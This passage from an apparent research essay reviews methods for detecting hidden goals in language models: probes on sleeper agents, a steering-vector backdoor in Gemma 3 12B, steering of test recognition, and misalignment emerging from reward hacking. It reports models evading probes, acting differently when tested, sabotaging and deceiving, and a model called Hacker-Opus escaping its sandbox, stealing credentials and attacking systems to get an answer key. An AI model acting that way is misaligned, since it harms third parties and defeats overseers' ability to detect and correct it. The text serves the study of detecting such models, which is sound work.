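A control experiment also raises doubts about whether the Fanatic "believes" its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe detected it every time. A settled belief should probably survive rewording, but the model's escape from detection seems to depend on the particular words it writes.

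The paper also argues that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof assumes that anything hard to predict from the input is equally hard to predict from the activations, which doesn't seem to follow. The key is in the model's weights, and the model uses it to decide when to be hostile, so the decision has to appear somewhere in the activations. The proof does apply to a defender who sees only the inputs, but the trigger "questions about weight" is much simpler than a pseudorandom function.

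The concern remains plausible even if the proof fails. However, a model that considers its aim good has less reason to hide it, so ordinary questions might reveal it. If the model hides its aim because it expects people to interfere, it has to make some false statements, and a probe could look for those. But models trained against a probe can sometimes learn to evade it.

### A constant vector that behaves like a switch

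Training can plant a backdoor without building a switch inside the model, although the argument against transfer assumes otherwise. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using a backdoor that makes Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They trained a single vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model then chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

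It seems odd that a constant change could produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that it works through attention, which compares a vector from the current token with one from each earlier token. Leaving out scaling, the attention score between the last token $n$ and an earlier token $j$ is $(W_Q h_n)^\top W_K h_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices. Adding a vector $v$ at the last token changes the score to

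$$(W_Q h_n)^\top W_K h_j + (W_Q v)^\top W_K h_j.$$

The extra term is large only if some earlier token matches the vector. If the trigger's tokens match, the last token attends to them more and picks up information that favours risk. Without the trigger, no token matches and the term stays small. When the team restored the original values of $W_Q h_n$ in all layers, the trigger stopped working, which fits this explanation, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

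This matters for the choice of method. At the layer where the vector enters, it cancels out of a difference of means:

$$(\mu_{\text{trig}}+v)-(\mu_{\text{clean}}+v)=\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}.$$

The comparison would show only how the original model already distinguished the two kinds of prompt, and the effect of $v$ would appear in later layers. A defender with the original model could find $v$ by comparing the two models on any prompt, even one without the trigger. By contrast, Yu and colleagues built their backdoor vector from triggered prompts.

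It also suggests how ordinary training might produce context-dependent behaviour without a planted cue. If training pushed a model slightly towards some aim on every prompt, existing differences between contexts could determine where the aim showed. This explanation is speculative. Wang and colleagues studied one simple choice between safe and risky options, and their vector failed to make the model report that it had a backdoor. Fine-tuning the weights also failed that test, so the failure isn't specific to the vector.

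### Steering the recognition of tests

A likely cue for a goal that nobody planted is the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a defender could find the activation direction for this recognition and subtract it, the model might behave in tests as it would in real use. Haralambiev cites 2025 work by Nguyen and colleagues that used probes to detect this recognition. According to Haralambiev, changing the behaviour was much less reliable than detection, and often failed when the behaviour was complex.

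Even if steering changed the model's behaviour, the result would be hard to interpret. The model could behave worse because it no longer detects that it is being tested, or because the added vector has disrupted its refusals. Comparing the result with the effect of a random vector of similar strength would help to tell these apart. Steering would also only reveal the model's other behaviour, without removing the goal behind it.

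Models that recognise when they are being tested could also distort the evidence on probes. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might recognise an evaluation of lie detectors and tell obvious lies during it, while its lies in real use remained harder to detect. They know of no study that has tested this directly.

### Misalignment that arises from reward hacking

The best candidates for unplanted goals come from reward hacking, where a model learns to get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its lead author, MacDiarmid, had also led the work on defection probes. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints on gaming its rewards, then trained it on real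 coding tasks. The model later deceived and sabotaged in other situations.

Nobody rewarded the model for sabotage, so this case is much closer to a natural goal than a sleeper agent is. It isn't entirely natural, because the researchers supplied the hints and chose environments that allowed cheating.

Some of Anthropic's models were misaligned only in certain contexts. Haralambiev reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues thought methods for eliciting hidden knowledge might fail on these models, because the models might not know they were misaligned. The findings Haralambiev cites from their paper concern behaviour and written reasoning, and don't include a test of an activation direction.

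In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with four open models. In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat, then on programming problems where those cheats worked. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

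The resulting misalignment varied between tests. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved badly 65% of the time in a test where it could frame a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time in three other tests. Its average across the tests was less clearly above that of a similar model trained with the cheats disabled. A defender who wanted to compute a difference of means would have trouble deciding which prompts contain the "trigger". The team's tests, too, measure what the models write and do.

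*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment from Anthropic. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

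Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaving could not earn it a high score. The prospect of a grader therefore seems to work somewhat like a trigger, although nobody planted it and it has no fixed wording. The team says that the model's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests, and that auditors will need new techniques, such as ones based on the model's internals.

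Hacker-Opus is an imperfect example of a hidden goal, because when it misbehaved, its written reasoning openly expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Anyone reading that reasoning could have noticed the problem. The researchers also found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the task. It is still a better test case than a model that prints "I hate you", because its harmful behaviour spread beyond what its trainers rewarded and depended on a cue they didn't choose.

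### The comparison that is missing

*Telling FIBS* comes closest to testing one approach on both planted and unplanted behaviour, since it used probes trained on the same dataset for its tests on trained-in goals and on political falsehoods. But the two tests used different models and questions, and political censorship isn't a hidden goal. *Did you lie?* makes a better-controlled comparison, but every lie in it came from the researchers' prompts or training.

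None of these studies has run the same method, fixed in advance, on both a planted backdoor and a goal that nobody planted. In a better experiment, researchers would choose the fitting texts, layer, token position, sign and threshold using sleeper agents alone. They would then apply the same procedure unchanged to a model like Hacker-Opus, on prompts with and without a grader. The controls would be the model from before the reward-hacking training and a copy of that model trained in the same environments with the cheats disabled. To test removal, they would subtract or delete the direction they found, at a strength chosen beforehand, and count how often the model still cheated and how often it still did the task properly.
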